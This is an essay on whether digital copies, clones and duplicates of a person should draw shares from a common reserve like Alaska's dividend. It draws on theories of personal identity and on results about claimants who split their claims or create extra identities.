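How fast a digital copy could multiply depends on its size, which nobody knows. Suppose that a working emulation takes up one petabyte (a million gigabytes), that each running copy can send a duplicate of itself at 100 gigabytes a second, and that enough hardware is available. Each round of copying then takes 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours, and doubles the number of copies, so one copy becomes 128 after seven rounds.

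| Way of adding 99 people | Until all 99 exist | Until all 99 are adults |
|---|---|---|
| One woman, one baby at a time | 74 years | 92 years |
| One woman, twins every time | 38 years | 56 years |
| 99 women carrying clones at once | 9 months | 19 years |
| Copying software | 19 hours | 19 hours |

The first two rows are impossible in practice, and the third assumes that every pregnancy succeeds. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and at that rate 99 clones would take about 27,000 eggs. The estimate in the last row could be far too high or far too low. If the file were a thousand times larger, seven rounds would take more than two years unless each copy used many connections in parallel. A shortage of hardware would also slow copying.

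Childhood is less of a delay than one might expect. Alaska pays newborns, so a clone would draw on a pool like Alaska's almost from birth. A cloning clinic also wouldn't have to wait for the first clones to grow up before making more, because it could keep using the same donor. Childhood matters mainly because somebody has to feed and look after each child for many years, which makes cloning a poor way to collect a small yearly payment. A digital copy could start work the day someone switched it on.

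The effect on other people also depends on the size of the pool. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 99 extra claimants cost everyone else 9% of their income. Alaska's pool is much larger, and the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* records 624,489 dividends of $1,702 in 2024. Splitting the same money among 99 more people would have cost everyone else 27 cents each. From 2018 to 2024, the number of dividends paid each year stayed between about 624,000 and 639,000, while the payment ranged from $992 to $3,284. The annual decision about how much to pay out therefore affects an Alaskan's dividend far more than other people's children do.

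But if the single copy kept doubling, there would be 1,048,576 copies after twenty rounds, or a little over two days on the same assumptions. If all of them had qualified in 2024, each dividend would have been $635. Lawmakers could protect the individual payment by fixing it in advance, as they did in 2025, when they set it at $1,000, according to the Chilkat Valley News. The cost of extra claimants would then fall on the state budget instead of on other recipients.

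One copy in a pool the size of Alaska's would cost every other person about a quarter of a cent. That loss is too small to justify reducing the original's share as soon as the first copy exists, unless the first copy makes thousands more likely. A rule that applies from the first copy therefore has to rest mainly on the argument that copying duplicates the original's claim.

### Duplicating an adult

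Suppose a machine scans Maria while she sleeps and builds a living, cell-for-cell copy of her, including her brain. When the two women wake up, both remember buying the house, taking out the loan and receiving last year's share. There is still only one house and one loan, and the lender can't collect twice. Both women have the same grounds for claiming the share, even though neither runs on a computer.

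The previous section's test was written for programs, but the second Maria passes it if "program" is replaced with "being". A rule that covered only software would exclude her for no good reason.

If the machine built an adult body with Maria's genes but a brain containing none of her memories, that person would need a great deal of help but would have no more claim to Maria's house than a clone has. If it instead put all of Maria's memories, character and aims into a body with different genes, the dispute over the house and the share would be just as hard as before.

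A human body does make one difference. The second Maria has two ways to argue for money from the reserve. She can say that she is Maria, in which case the two women have to settle who gets the existing share. Or she can say that she is a new human and gets her own share, as a baby does. A digital copy can't easily make the second argument, because the reserve excludes new digital minds.

Alaska's law would not settle the matter. The second Maria would seem to be a natural person, but applicants other than newborn and newly adopted children must have lived in the state throughout the previous year. Both women would sincerely swear that they had, although only one of their bodies had existed that long. This objection would disappear once the second Maria had lived there for a full qualifying year, though her citizenship might still be in question.

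Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The second Maria would therefore matter as much as the first. But they add that equal status does not always require equal treatment. Digital minds may need different rules on reproduction, for example, because they are so easy to copy. The same reasoning would apply to human bodies if a machine could produce adults by the thousand. A reserve could then deny each duplicate a new share without implying that duplicates were lesser people. Its rules would need to include this limit explicitly, since every duplicate would qualify under a rule of "biological humans only".

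### Mass cloning

Suppose someone uses artificial wombs to produce a million clones of one donor in a year. None of the babies would remember being the donor or have any claim to the donor's share. Yet if all of them had qualified for Alaska's dividend in 2024, each person's payment would have dropped from $1,702 to $654. A million genetically different babies would have had the same effect, so a limit aimed only at clones would not address the cause, which is the number of new recipients.

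The clones might still act together. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines clans of clones who are deeply loyal to one another and have their own schools and private languages, and it expects these clans to be enormously powerful in politics. It also expects much disagreement within each clan, because political and religious views are not very heritable. Digital copies, by contrast, would start out with the same opinions and the same plans for the money.

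Dividing the donor's share among the clones would be a bad response. Each would get about a millionth of a share because of a person they might never meet, who might have contributed only a skin cell. It would make more sense to impose a quota or bond on whoever runs the wombs, like those Shulman and Bostrom suggest for their imaginary baby-making reactor.

Part of the difference between clones and digital copies is only speed, and new technology could narrow that gap. If clones were exempt from the rule on copying just because pregnancy is slow, working artificial wombs would remove the reason for the exemption. It is safer to base the exemption on the fact that clones inherit no one's memories or commitments, and to set a separate limit on the mass production of claimants by any method.

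## Whether the original and the copies still have a claim

Unlike a clone, which inherits only the donor's genes, a digital copy of Maria would remember receiving her share and would expect to keep receiving it. It could ask for money on two grounds. The first is that it is Maria, or near enough, so at least part of her old entitlement belongs to it. This depends on what makes someone the same person, which philosophers have long disputed. The second is that it exists and has needs, whoever it is, and somebody has a duty to meet them. This depends on who should pay for the people that others create, which is also disputed.

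### Parfit's two cases

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes the imaginary branch-line case, which philosophers still argue about. A machine scans a man on Earth and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica of him. The scan damages the man's heart, and he will die within days. He talks by video to the replica, who loves the man's wife, intends to finish his book and can expect forty more years of life.

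In the other case, which Parfit calls My Division, he has a dying body and his two identical brothers have dying brains. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. Parfit assumes that either half can do everything the whole brain does, and people have survived with only one working hemisphere. Two people wake up, each with Parfit's memories and character, and each sure that he is Parfit.

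If the surgeons had saved only one half of his brain, he would have survived as that person, so it is hard to see how saving both could kill him. Neither of the two people is a better candidate for being him. He cannot be both, because they are separate people who might meet years later to play tennis and not recognise each other. Parfit concludes that "Which one is he?" is an empty question. Likewise, when the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone who knew all about the two new parties had nothing more to learn about which of them, if either, was the old one.

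Parfit thinks the best description of his own division is that neither of the new people is him, but that this hardly matters, because his relation to each contains everything that ordinary survival contains. He compares treating division as death to refusing a drug that would double one's years of life, except that in division the extra years run at the same time. He calls the relation that matters R. It consists of memories, intentions and other psychological links, or overlapping chains of them, and he allows any cause to produce them, including a scanner. He thinks personal identity is R plus the condition that only one future person has it, and that this condition adds little value.

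Copying a living person resembles the branch-line case more than My Division, because the original keeps the whole brain and the copy gets only information. Parfit treats the man on Earth and his replica as two people, since one feels nothing when the other pinches himself. Maria would therefore remain the same person and keep her entitlement. But Parfit also thinks that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. If Maria died a week after the scan, the pool's administrators would be right that the holder was dead, but on Parfit's view her death would matter little.

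Under his formal definition of identity, a later person is the earlier one only if nobody else is also psychologically continuous with the earlier one. If any cause of continuity counts, one could read this as meaning that Maria ceased to exist when her copy woke up, even though she never left her chair. A version that accepts only the normal causes of memory avoids this result. No sensible law would treat a living woman as dead because her copy was running on a computer elsewhere, so legislators should not copy a philosopher's definition directly into a statute.

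### Three other answers

The philosopher David Lewis held that two people were present all along. On his view, a person is made of stages spread over time, as a road is made of stretches, and two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, give his definition of a person as a set of stages that are all R-related to one another and that is not part of any larger such set. If Maria will later be two people, there are two such sets, which share every stage until the copying. No one dies or begins to exist at that moment. To match ordinary speech, Lewis counts people who share all their stages at a given time as one person at that time.

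On this view, if a scan can supply the R-relation, both later people held the old entitlement. It doesn't follow that each should now get a full one, because they shared an income while they shared a body, and the natural thing to do when they separate is to divide it. A lawyer for the copy could reply that each had been owed a full share from birth and had been living on half.

Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, defends Lewis's view against the philosopher Jacob Ross, who argues that it has strange ethical consequences. Ross imagines a person who must choose between having one successor, tortured for ten years, and having two, one tortured for ten years and the other for nine, with a coin deciding which. The person seems to face ten years of torture with one successor but an average of 9.5 with two, so self-interest would favour the outcome with more suffering.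 Noonan replies that if there will be two successors, there is no single chooser who faces that average. Before the division, each of the two can only think "we". By the same reasoning, Maria could not comfort herself under the keep rule with a fifty per cent chance of waking up as the one with the income, because there would be two people, one certain to get it and the other certain not to.

Robert Nozick proposed the closest-continuer view, on which a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and nobody else continues you as closely or more closely. Noonan describes the ban on equally good candidates as the standard repair to psychological theories of identity. While Maria is alive, she is her own closest continuer, because she has the same brain, body and memories and the copy has only the memories. If an upload destroys her brain and leaves one copy, that copy may be close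 enough to inherit her share. But if technicians start two copies at the same moment, neither is Maria on this view, because both continue her equally closely.

This view makes a copy's inheritance depend on events that have nothing to do with it. A lone copy would receive the share, but not if someone in another country had made a second copy at the same time. Bernard Williams objected to theories with this feature, arguing that whether two people are identical should depend only on them and the relations between them. The view also gives each of two copies with equal claims a reason to conceal or delete the other. When two heirs have equally good claims to an estate, courts usually divide it instead of giving it to neither.

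The last answer is that the biological human goes on living. Paul Snowdon and Eric Olson hold that each of us is an animal, and Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that each of us goes where our body goes. On either view, Maria remains the same person after a scan, just as she would after being photographed. She keeps the entitlement, and the copy is somebody else with misleading memories. An upload that destroys her brain kills her, and her share ends.

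Otsuka (2017) reaches a similar verdict on copies in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, without claiming that we are animals. He thinks a person who divides is like an amoeba, which ceases to exist but becomes each of two new amoebas. In My Division, a working part of the brain lives on in each successor. When a machine destroys someone and builds a replica from data, no part of them lives on, and the replica merely replaces them. Otsuka would dread the torture of people he was about to become, but not the torture of a replica. If the replica were going to spend the evening with a film star he had always admired, he would feel envy instead of anticipation.

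Otsuka relies heavily on such reactions, which not everyone shares. Parfit and others ask why it should matter that the link between two minds runs for a while through wires instead of neurons. Otsuka answers that a person is a thing, and some part of a thing has to remain in what it becomes. Bostrom and Shulman disagree, holding that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy an interest in survival, as they think emulation can.

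| View | Original alive, one copy | Brain destroyed, one copy | Brain destroyed, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | The original, though the copy has most of what matters | The copy, if a scan is an acceptable cause | Nobody strictly, though both have what matters |
| Lewis | Both, if a scan can link stages | The copy, on the same condition | Both, on the same condition |
| Closest continuer | The original | The copy, if close enough | Nobody |
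| Human animal or body | The original | Nobody | Nobody |
| Otsuka | The original | Nobody | Nobody |

While the original is alive, only Lewis's view gives the copy an equal claim to the old entitlement, which the two would share as a single income. The theories disagree much more once the original is dead, so a legislature that dealt only with living originals could leave most of the dispute unresolved.

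### Registering a body or a line

The state might avoid the dispute by attaching each entitlement to a living body registered at birth and paying whoever has that body. After an ordinary scan, it would pay Maria but not her copies. Administrators could check this easily without having to decide who anyone was.

However, a register of bodies would misidentify the survivor of a brain transplant. Parfit imagines surgeons putting his whole brain into the body of a twin whose own brain is dying, and he compares this to receiving a new heart, only with more new parts. The register would record that the twin was alive and Parfit was dead. The pool would still give out one share, so the neighbours would be unaffected, but the survivor would be assigned the wrong name, debts and will. Registering brains instead would fix this case but not My Division, in which two people each have half of the registered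 brain.

The alternative is to register lines of descent, with one entry for each human birth. Maria's entry would carry one share however many minds descended from her, and administrators would not need to decide which of them was Maria. Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for this by suggesting that related AI instances may have collective rights and responsibilities, for example in intellectual property or a reputation. They point out that such instances may resemble each other more than a person resembles their own younger self, and we already hold old people responsible for what they did when young.

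If an original and all their copies share one entry, extra copies don't reduce anyone else's share, whichever theory of identity is true. But the original and the copies could still disagree about who controls the money, and the answer to that does depend on the theory. An animalist would say that it all belongs to the living original, while a follower of David Lewis would call the copy a co-owner.

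The register also needs a rule for ending an entry, because a line might continue after the original human dies. Suppose ten people die and ten babies are born each year in a community of 1,000. The number of shares stays the same if each share ends at death. But if every dying person leaves a copy that keeps the share, there will be 2,000 shares after a century, and each holder will get half as much from a fixed pool, even though no line has ever had more than one share. If the reserve is meant for biological humans, including those not yet born, somebody has to decide whether a copy with no living original may hold a share, and for how long.

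The law also cannot simply wait for philosophers to establish who survives copying, because its own rules may partly determine the answer. Briggs and Nolan discuss a theory by David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West, on which who survives what depends partly on social practices, including how property passes from one person-stage to the next. On this theory, if one society treats teleportation as death and another treats it as a quick way to go on holiday, each is right about its own members. If the theory is correct, paying Maria's share to her copy could help to make the copy Maria. Philosophers still disagree about this approach. Muñoz-Corcuera (2024), in *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?*, uses it to answer Noonan's argument that Parfit's reasoning from fission must fail.

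### People who plan to divide

Lewis's view causes a different problem before any copying takes place. Briggs and Nolan show this by combining his view with the ideas that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, and that we measure well-being by adding up (or averaging) how well each person fares.

They imagine six people dividing a cherry pie. One slice gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so the whole pie gives 63. With six ordinary people, the best division is one slice each. Then one of the six says they will be divided into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred people are already sitting in that person's chair. If the other five give up their slices, they lose 5 × 32 = 160 units, but each of the hundred gains 31 units by enjoying the whole pie instead of one slice. Those gains total 3,100 units,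 so the five should hand over their slices.

Averaging gives the same answer. Under the same assumptions, the 105 people would average 60 units if the hundred had the whole pie and 32 if everyone had a slice. Briggs and Nolan's averages differ from these but favour the same side. The result also doesn't depend on any benefit after the division, since everyone will have digested the pie by then.

A reserve that counted people in this way would be easy to exploit. Suppose Maria belongs to the earlier pool of 1,000 people and firmly intends to make 99 copies next year. If she already counts as 100 people, everyone else gives up resources this year for all 99 copies, before any of them exist. If she then changed her mind, Lewis's view would imply that she had been only one person all along, but the administrators could not have known this when they gave her the resources.

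Even without copying, one very long-lived human could exhaust any pool in which we reserved a share for each person, as Lewis defines persons. Lewis imagined a man, Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose memories, ambitions and character change completely every 137 years. If stages more than 137 years apart are not R-related, every 137-year stretch of his life is a separate person. Briggs and Nolan point out that if time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people would then be present at his 300th birthday party.

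An obvious remedy is to use Lewis's own way of counting people at a time, which gives a count of six people around the pie. Briggs and Nolan reject this for a fundamental moral theory, because such a theory should be about making the world better as a whole, not just at one moment. They find it more promising to add up the well-being of person-stages instead of persons. This has a problem too, because many people think a life that goes from misery to happiness is better than the same life in reverse, though the stages add up to the same total.

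These objections do little damage to a reserve. An administrator paying this year's share can count the claimants who exist this year, without measuring the goodness of the world or the shape of anyone's life. Briggs and Nolan's argument therefore gives a good reason never to pay for copies that are only planned, but no reason to pay Maria less after she makes them. Once a copy is running, a count of the people who exist at that time is two, so counting this way doesn't prevent dilution after copying.

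### A share for existing people

One might defend the reserve by appealing to a person-affecting view, on which we owe more to people who already exist than to people we might create. Such views typically imply that nobody has to create extra happy people, and the stricter ones forbid creating them if that makes anyone who already exists worse off. Thornley (2024) argues in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that fission poses a serious problem for such views.

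He imagines surgeons dividing Anna's brain between two new bodies, producing Lefty and Righty. The numbers below measure how well each life, or part of a life, goes. The last column gives the total if Lefty and Righty each count for half.

| Option | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty | Total at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | none | none | 80 |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 | 170 |
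| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

If Lefty and Righty are both extra people, the stricter views forbid Split A, because Anna's own part of the story drops from 80 to 70. But Split A seems much better for Anna, who would have two wonderful futures with everything that could matter in survival. Counting only Lefty or only Righty as extra would be arbitrary, since nothing distinguishes them.

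Perhaps Lefty and Righty are each half extra, or one of them is extra but it is indeterminate which. Either idea suggests counting each at half weight. Thornley objects using Splits B and C. Split B seems better for Anna than no split, because with Lefty alone she would have 10 + 90 = 100 instead of 80, and adding Righty's modestly good life doesn't harm her. Split C seems better still, since its two futures are more equal and add up to 120, compared with 100 in Split B. So Split C is better for Anna than no split. But at half weight Split C scores only 10 + 120/2 = 70, compared with 80 for no split, so a view meant to protect Anna would imply rejecting it.

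The remaining answer is that neither is extra. Then every future person who splits from an existing one counts in full, and the problems that person-affecting views were meant to avoid return. Suppose a community could split each of its happy members so many times that every resulting life was barely worth living. If we must always maximize total well-being, we would be required to split them once the numbers were large enough. We could also be required to split one person again instead of relieving someone else's suffering.

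The same choice arises for a reserve. If copies are extra people, administrators can ignore them, but they may then neglect something that matters to the reserve's holders almost as much as survival. If copies are existing people and each counts in full, every copy is entitled to what Maria has, and shares are diluted again. Administrators who aimed for the largest total benefit might reward people for copying themselves. With a pool of 1,000,000 units and digital minds that need 1 unit a year, they could end up supporting nearly a million copies at subsistence.

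A reserve can avoid some of the problems Thornley raises for person-affecting views because it gives out equal entitlements and does not try to maximise anything. Thornley allows that the views themselves can avoid these problems by giving up adding or maximising, but he thinks this helps them little as theories, because rival theories can do the same. A reserve doesn't have to be better than a rival theory. It can treat the copies as continuing Maria's existing claim rather than each creating a new one. Dividing that claim doesn't halve the weight of each copy's well-being, so a copy's pain would still matter as much as anyone else's.

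Digital copying may not raise the problem in full, because Lefty and Righty each have half of Anna's living brain, while Maria's copy is made from a scan and has no part of hers. Otsuka could accept everything Thornley says about Anna and still call Maria's copy an extra person. Thornley also sketches a quicker argument, which he has some sympathy for but does not rely on: questions of personal identity are empty, and our obligations cannot depend on an empty question. If that is right, "protect the people who already exist" is too vague a rule once people can copy themselves, and the law has to base the limit on something else.

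### Who should pay for new people

Suppose the copy is a new person with no claim based on Maria's past. It still needs computing power, and somebody has to provide it. Political philosophers have argued about a similar question about children, mostly within theories of equal resources. In Ronald Dworkin's influential version, justice requires that people start with equal resources and then bear the consequences of their own choices.

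In *Equal Justice* (1991), Eric Rakowski argued that a child is entitled to a fair share of resources like anyone else, but that the parents should provide it from their own share because they chose to have the child. Other people have received no more than they were due, so he thought it would be unfair to leave them with less because of the parents' choice.

In *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995), Paula Casal and Andrew Williams argued that justice need not require others to subsidise parents whose children turn out to be useful to society, but may require taxes on parents if having children threatens to make others worse off. Serena Olsaretti gave non-parents a stronger reason to contribute in *Children as Public Goods?* (2013). She argued that when a society uses the next generation's taxes to pay for everyone's pensions, its institutions deliberately share out the benefits that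 parents have produced, and fairness then favours sharing the costs as well.

None of these philosophers was writing about copies, but Rakowski's argument seems stronger for copies than for children. Parents sometimes conceive by accident, and a society without children would end, but a person has to arrange to copy their mind, and society can continue without such copying.

How much the copier would pay depends on what the copy is owed. Suppose Maria receives 1,000 units a year and needs 120 to live on, while a copy needs 1. If she owes copies only what they need to keep running, she can support 880 of them and still have enough to live on. If she owes each copy a fair share equal to her own, one copy would take everything she has. Rakowski's principle gives children the larger amount. Anyone applying it to copies would have to decide whether equality between a human and a digital mind means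 equal money or an equally good life. If it means an equally good life, the amount Maria owes could be quite small.

Under Casal and Williams's asymmetry, the neighbours would not have to subsidise Maria just because her copies did useful work, but charging her would be justified if the copies drew on the pool and so reduced everyone else's income. If the copies support themselves and draw nothing from the pool, this reason for charging her no longer applies.

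Olsaretti's argument poses a problem for a reserve that depends on taxing digital minds. If the state taxed the copies' wages and put the money into a pool that benefits only biological humans, those humans would share the gains from copying while Maria and her copies bore all the costs. A fair scheme might exempt copies from the tax or use the revenue to fund a basic safety net. The argument would have less force if competition pushed wages down to running costs, as Shulman and Bostrom fear, because there would be little left to tax.

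The comparison with children assumes that copying creates a new person. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might instead be another instance of the same person. The copy would then have no claim to support as Maria's offspring, but it would still have needs. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. Two instances of Maria would need twice the computing power and could suffer twice as much, even if they counted as one person.

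### Equal status and fast reproduction

Maria's copy could object that all these arguments treat it as a burden from the start. It could appeal to the same two principles that gave Maria's cell-for-cell duplicate equal moral status. Shulman and Bostrom take these principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, minds that differ only in what they are made of have the same moral status. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, so do minds that differ only in how they came to exist.

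These principles protect faithful emulations more clearly than other kinds of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman mention some theories that might allow exceptions. Mary Anne Warren thinks that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they do for pets and babies. Shelly Kagan thinks that a being's status can depend on what it might easily have been. Neither theory gives much reason to rank Maria's copy below Maria, since the copy has all her abilities and cares about the same friends.

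One common defence of favouring humans would support the copy's claim. It holds that a human community could favour its own members over digital outsiders, as most states favour their members over strangers. Shulman and Bostrom reply that some digital minds will be part of our social lives, and may be closer to us than a human on the other side of the world. Maria's copy knows her street, her colleagues and her family's jokes, so if belonging earns a share, the copy has a better case than a newly arrived human.

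One ground Bostrom and Shulman give for treating minds of equal status unequally is that some were made by illegal mass replication. These copies might face limits on their political power that similar minds with another origin would not. The limits would discourage such copying and reduce its effects.

Part of the reasoning behind this exception also applies to money. If nobody can gain extra shares by making copies, nobody will make them for that purpose. But the exception covers only copying that is both illegal and large-scale, so it doesn't apply to a single lawful copy. It also limits votes, and a person can live without a vote but not without computing power or food. At most, the exception supports refusing new shares to mass-produced copies, but not leaving them with nothing.

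Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any such measure by asking whether we would accept it for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. They apply this test in their baby-making reactor example and in their suggestion about sharing votes with duplicates. If we would accept such limits on humans who could reproduce that fast, we may also accept them for digital minds.

Suppose Maria used the reactor to produce fifty babies without posting a bond. We might fine her, forbid her to use the reactor again and make her spend her income on the babies. Few people would think it right to let the babies go hungry because she had broken the rules. The test therefore supports strict controls on whoever makes new minds, preferably imposed before those minds exist. It gives much weaker support to measures that burden the minds themselves.

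The comparison is imperfect, since a baby needs years of care and a copy could look for work at once. The test also depends on what existing people would accept, and they benefit from the limits. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used arguments for special treatment of their own group to justify oppression, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

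### The copies did not choose to be made

Unlike a child, who never consented to being born, Maria's copy remembers asking for the scan and signing a form that set out the rules on shares.

Whether that memory binds the copy depends on who the copy is. On Lewis's view, two people signed as Maria, and the copy is one of them. On Otsuka's view, the copy is a new person who remembers somebody else's decision. Parfit calls memories that can come from another person's life "quasi-memories". He would add that the copy also inherits Maria's intentions, so it will probably endorse the decision at first. It may feel differently after a month of living its own life without an income.

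Despite this uncertainty, both sides must be consistent about who the copy is. If the state holds the copy to Maria's signature because the copy is Maria, it can't also deny the copy any part of her share because the copy is someone else. The copy likewise can't claim her income as its own and then disown the decision that created it. If the copy is Maria, it has a claim to part of one share and bears some responsibility for the copying. If it is a new person, it bears no responsibility for the copying, but its claim is to support from its maker and not to Maria's entitlement itself.

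Consent given in advance would be weak protection. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably safeguard even AIs as capable as human adults. Someone unusually willing to accept bad terms could copy themselves into an enormous exploited underclass whose members would all remember agreeing. They say that an AI that can judge its own creation should be made and treated so that it is likely to approve of having been created, and that we should avoid creating minds likely to be miserable even if those minds would approve. By that standard, Maria would still have to provide for a copy that later had nothing to live on, even though she had signed.

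If the original could not or would not support her copy, someone else would have to. Bostrom and Shulman place the duty to consider the welfare of AIs with moral status on society as well as on whoever starts a particular instance. That would give an abandoned copy a claim on the general budget, though not necessarily on the reserve. But a state that rescued every abandoned copy would encourage people to make more, and if their number doubled every few hours, the state could soon run out of money. Requiring a bond before the scan would discourage careless copying and leave the copy with something to live on.

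## Keep, split or lose: the rules compared

A legislature that bars copies from drawing new shares from the reserve must still decide who gets the one share that the original held before copying. The possible rules are easiest to compare by the total that a whole line receives. Let *k* be the number of members in the line, including the original, and let *T*(*k*) be the total they receive from the pool each year.

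In the running example, 1,000 people share 1,000,000 units a year. Suppose Maria makes 99 copies, so her line has 100 members. Under the keep and split rules, *T*(*k*) is always 1,000 units. Maria gets all of it under the keep rule, while each of the 100 members gets 10 under the split rule. Under the lose rule, *T*(1) is 1,000 and *T*(*k*) is 0 for any larger line. If the administrators divide the forfeited share among the other 999 people, each of them gets about 1,001.

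Two variants fall between these rules. The pool could pay one share into a line account, which the members would divide by agreement among themselves. Or the original could keep the full share if they post a bond to support each copy.

| Rule | Total for a line of *k* | Maria gets | Each of 99 copies gets | Each other person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-head counting | 1,000,000*k*/(999 + *k*) | 910 | 910 | 910 |
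| Keep | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Split | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lose | 0 if *k* is 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 1,001 |
| Line account | 1,000 | As agreed | As agreed | 1,000 |
| Keep with a bond | 1,000 | 1,000 | Living costs, from the bond | 1,000 |

The comparison is new, but most of the ideas behind it come from earlier discussions of votes and legal rights rather than income. The split rule resembles the vote-sharing that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, and the bond adapts their idea for parents. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley leaves open whether to "split or assign" an original's single vote and set of rights, so his proposal fits both the split rule and the keep rule. He also counts the whole line as one unit of moral worth, which none of the rules in the table requires.

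### Why the line's total should stay the same

Per-head counting lets a line raise its income by dividing. A different rule could make a line poorer whenever it divides. Keeping *T* constant is provably the only way to avoid both.

When a line of *k* members makes one more copy, it does not gain if *T*(*k* + 1) is no larger than *T*(*k*), and it does not lose if *T*(*k* + 1) is no smaller. If both hold for every *k*, each total equals the one before it, so they all equal *T*(1), which is one share. Conversely, if *T* is constant, copying never changes the total. A rule with this property can be called neutral.

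Under neutrality, copying also leaves the neighbours' shares unchanged, provided that the administrators pay out the whole pool and treat all uncopied people alike. Before anyone copies, each person gets 1,000 units. If Maria copies herself, her line still gets 1,000, which leaves 999,000 for the 999 others, or 1,000 each. If her neighbour Tom then copies himself too, each of their lines must get what it would have had without its own copying, which is 1,000. That leaves 998,000 for the other 998 people, again 1,000 each. The same reasoning applies to each further person who copies, so every line still has one share even if everyone copies.

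The keep and split rules and the two variants are all neutral, so the choice among them has to depend on what happens inside the line. The lose rule is not neutral, because the total falls from 1,000 to 0 with the first copy. Its supporters would say the loss is intended. But making people poorer for copying goes further than stopping them from profiting at their neighbours' expense, so the lose rule needs an extra justification that the keep and split rules do not.

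A reserve is neutral if nobody makes or avoids copies because of what the pool will pay. People may still have other financial reasons to make or avoid copies, since copies can earn wages and cost money to run.

### Bankrupt firms and false names

Economists have proved related results about creditors. When a firm owes more than it has, a creditor might get more by presenting one debt as several. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) gives the example of a firm that owes its four creditors 100, 200, 300 and 400 but has only 400 left. One method of division, the Talmudic rule, pays every creditor the same amount in such a case, except that nobody gets more than half of their claim. The creditors therefore receive 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the last creditor splits the claim into two claims of 200, perhaps by transferring half to a subsidiary, each claim receives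 87.5, for a total of 175 instead of 125.

The Talmudic rule can also reward creditors for merging. If the same firm has 700 left, the two smallest creditors receive about 167 in total if they claim separately but 200 if they merge their claims. de Frutos proves that paying everyone in proportion to their claim is the only rule that never rewards splitting or merging. Under that rule, the largest creditor in the first example would get 160 for one claim of 400, or 80 for each of two claims of 200.

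If we apply this to the reserve, every original starts with a claim of size one, which copying can divide but not increase. Under the split rule, Maria and her copies each hold a hundredth of a claim. Under the keep rule, Maria holds the whole claim and her copies hold nothing. Either way, their claims add up to one, so a pool divided in proportion to claims gives Maria and her copies 1,000 units in total.

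Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, help to explain what goes wrong with per-head counting. If the list of claimants is fixed, equal division is quite safe. Claimants cannot gain by shifting claims among themselves, because the payments ignore the size of claims altogether. The trouble starts when someone can add names to the list. With at least three potential claimants, Ju and colleagues prove that a rule is safe against both merging and splitting exactly when it meets three conditions:

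- no group can change its total by moving claims among its members;
- a claimant with a claim of zero receives nothing;
- adding or removing such a claimant changes nobody else's payment.

Equal division violates the last two because it gives a claimant who is owed nothing as much as a real creditor, which leaves less for everyone else.

Maria's copy could fairly object that it is not an empty name. The theorems take the claims as given, so they cannot show that copying divides a claim instead of creating another. That depends on whether the copy continues Maria or is a new person. But the theorems do show that once a legislature decides that copying creates no new claim, it has very little freedom in setting the line's total.

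Computer scientists have studied people who invent extra identities. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, call a mechanism false-name-proof if everyone does best by appearing under at most one identity. In their example, a mechanism splits a reward of 10 equally among all the identities that appear. A player faces three other identities and can create their own for 0.1 each. After costs, the player gets 2.4 with one identity, 3.8 with two, and the most, about 6.8, with 14.

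The same formula gives a much worse result for the reserve if a copy needs 1 unit a year to run and the administrators count per head. The most profitable size for Maria's line is then about 30,600 members. At that size, the line would collect about 97% of the pool and everyone else would get about 32 units each, while a human in this example needs 120 to live on.

*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) finds the same weakness in contests that pay entrants for pushing a record forward. If a prize *P* is split equally among everyone who qualifies, an entrant who faces *c* rivals and has made enough progress to qualify under *j* names can raise their winnings from *P*/(*c* + 1) to *jP*/(*c* + *j*). With 999 rivals and 100 names, this is the same gain that Maria's line makes under per-head counting. The reserve is easier to exploit, however, because a copy would qualify under per-head counting just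 by existing. In the contest, each false name needs enough real progress to qualify, which limits how many names an entrant can use.

Paying lines instead of individuals requires administrators to know who belongs to which line. If they do not know, they could use a method that Mazorra Roig and Della Penna call "pie shrinking with crowding", which reduces the total payout as more claimants appear. If identities are free to create, claiming under two of them must not pay more than claiming under one, so the payment to each claimant has to fall by at least half whenever another one arrives. Even if a lone claimant could have the whole pool, eleven claimants could each have at most 1/1,024 of it, and about 99% of the money would go unspent. With a thousand claimants, each payment would be practically nothing. The reserve could therefore hardly work without a register of lines, although a register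 may be intrusive and expensive.

### Sharing a vote and sharing an income

The split rule is most attractive when applied to votes. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong thread about democracy among emulations, one participant proposes to conserve voting power. Everyone alive today starts with one vote, and anyone who makes a copy divides their voting power with it. Making a copy that shares its original's political opinions therefore does not affect any election, and results change only when somebody changes their mind.

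Suppose Maria's 100 members each have a hundredth of a vote, and 60 come to prefer one party while 40 prefer another. The line then gives 0.6 of a vote to the first party and 0.4 to the second, which seems to represent its members' views fairly. No member has lost anything essential, because a person doesn't need a whole vote to survive.

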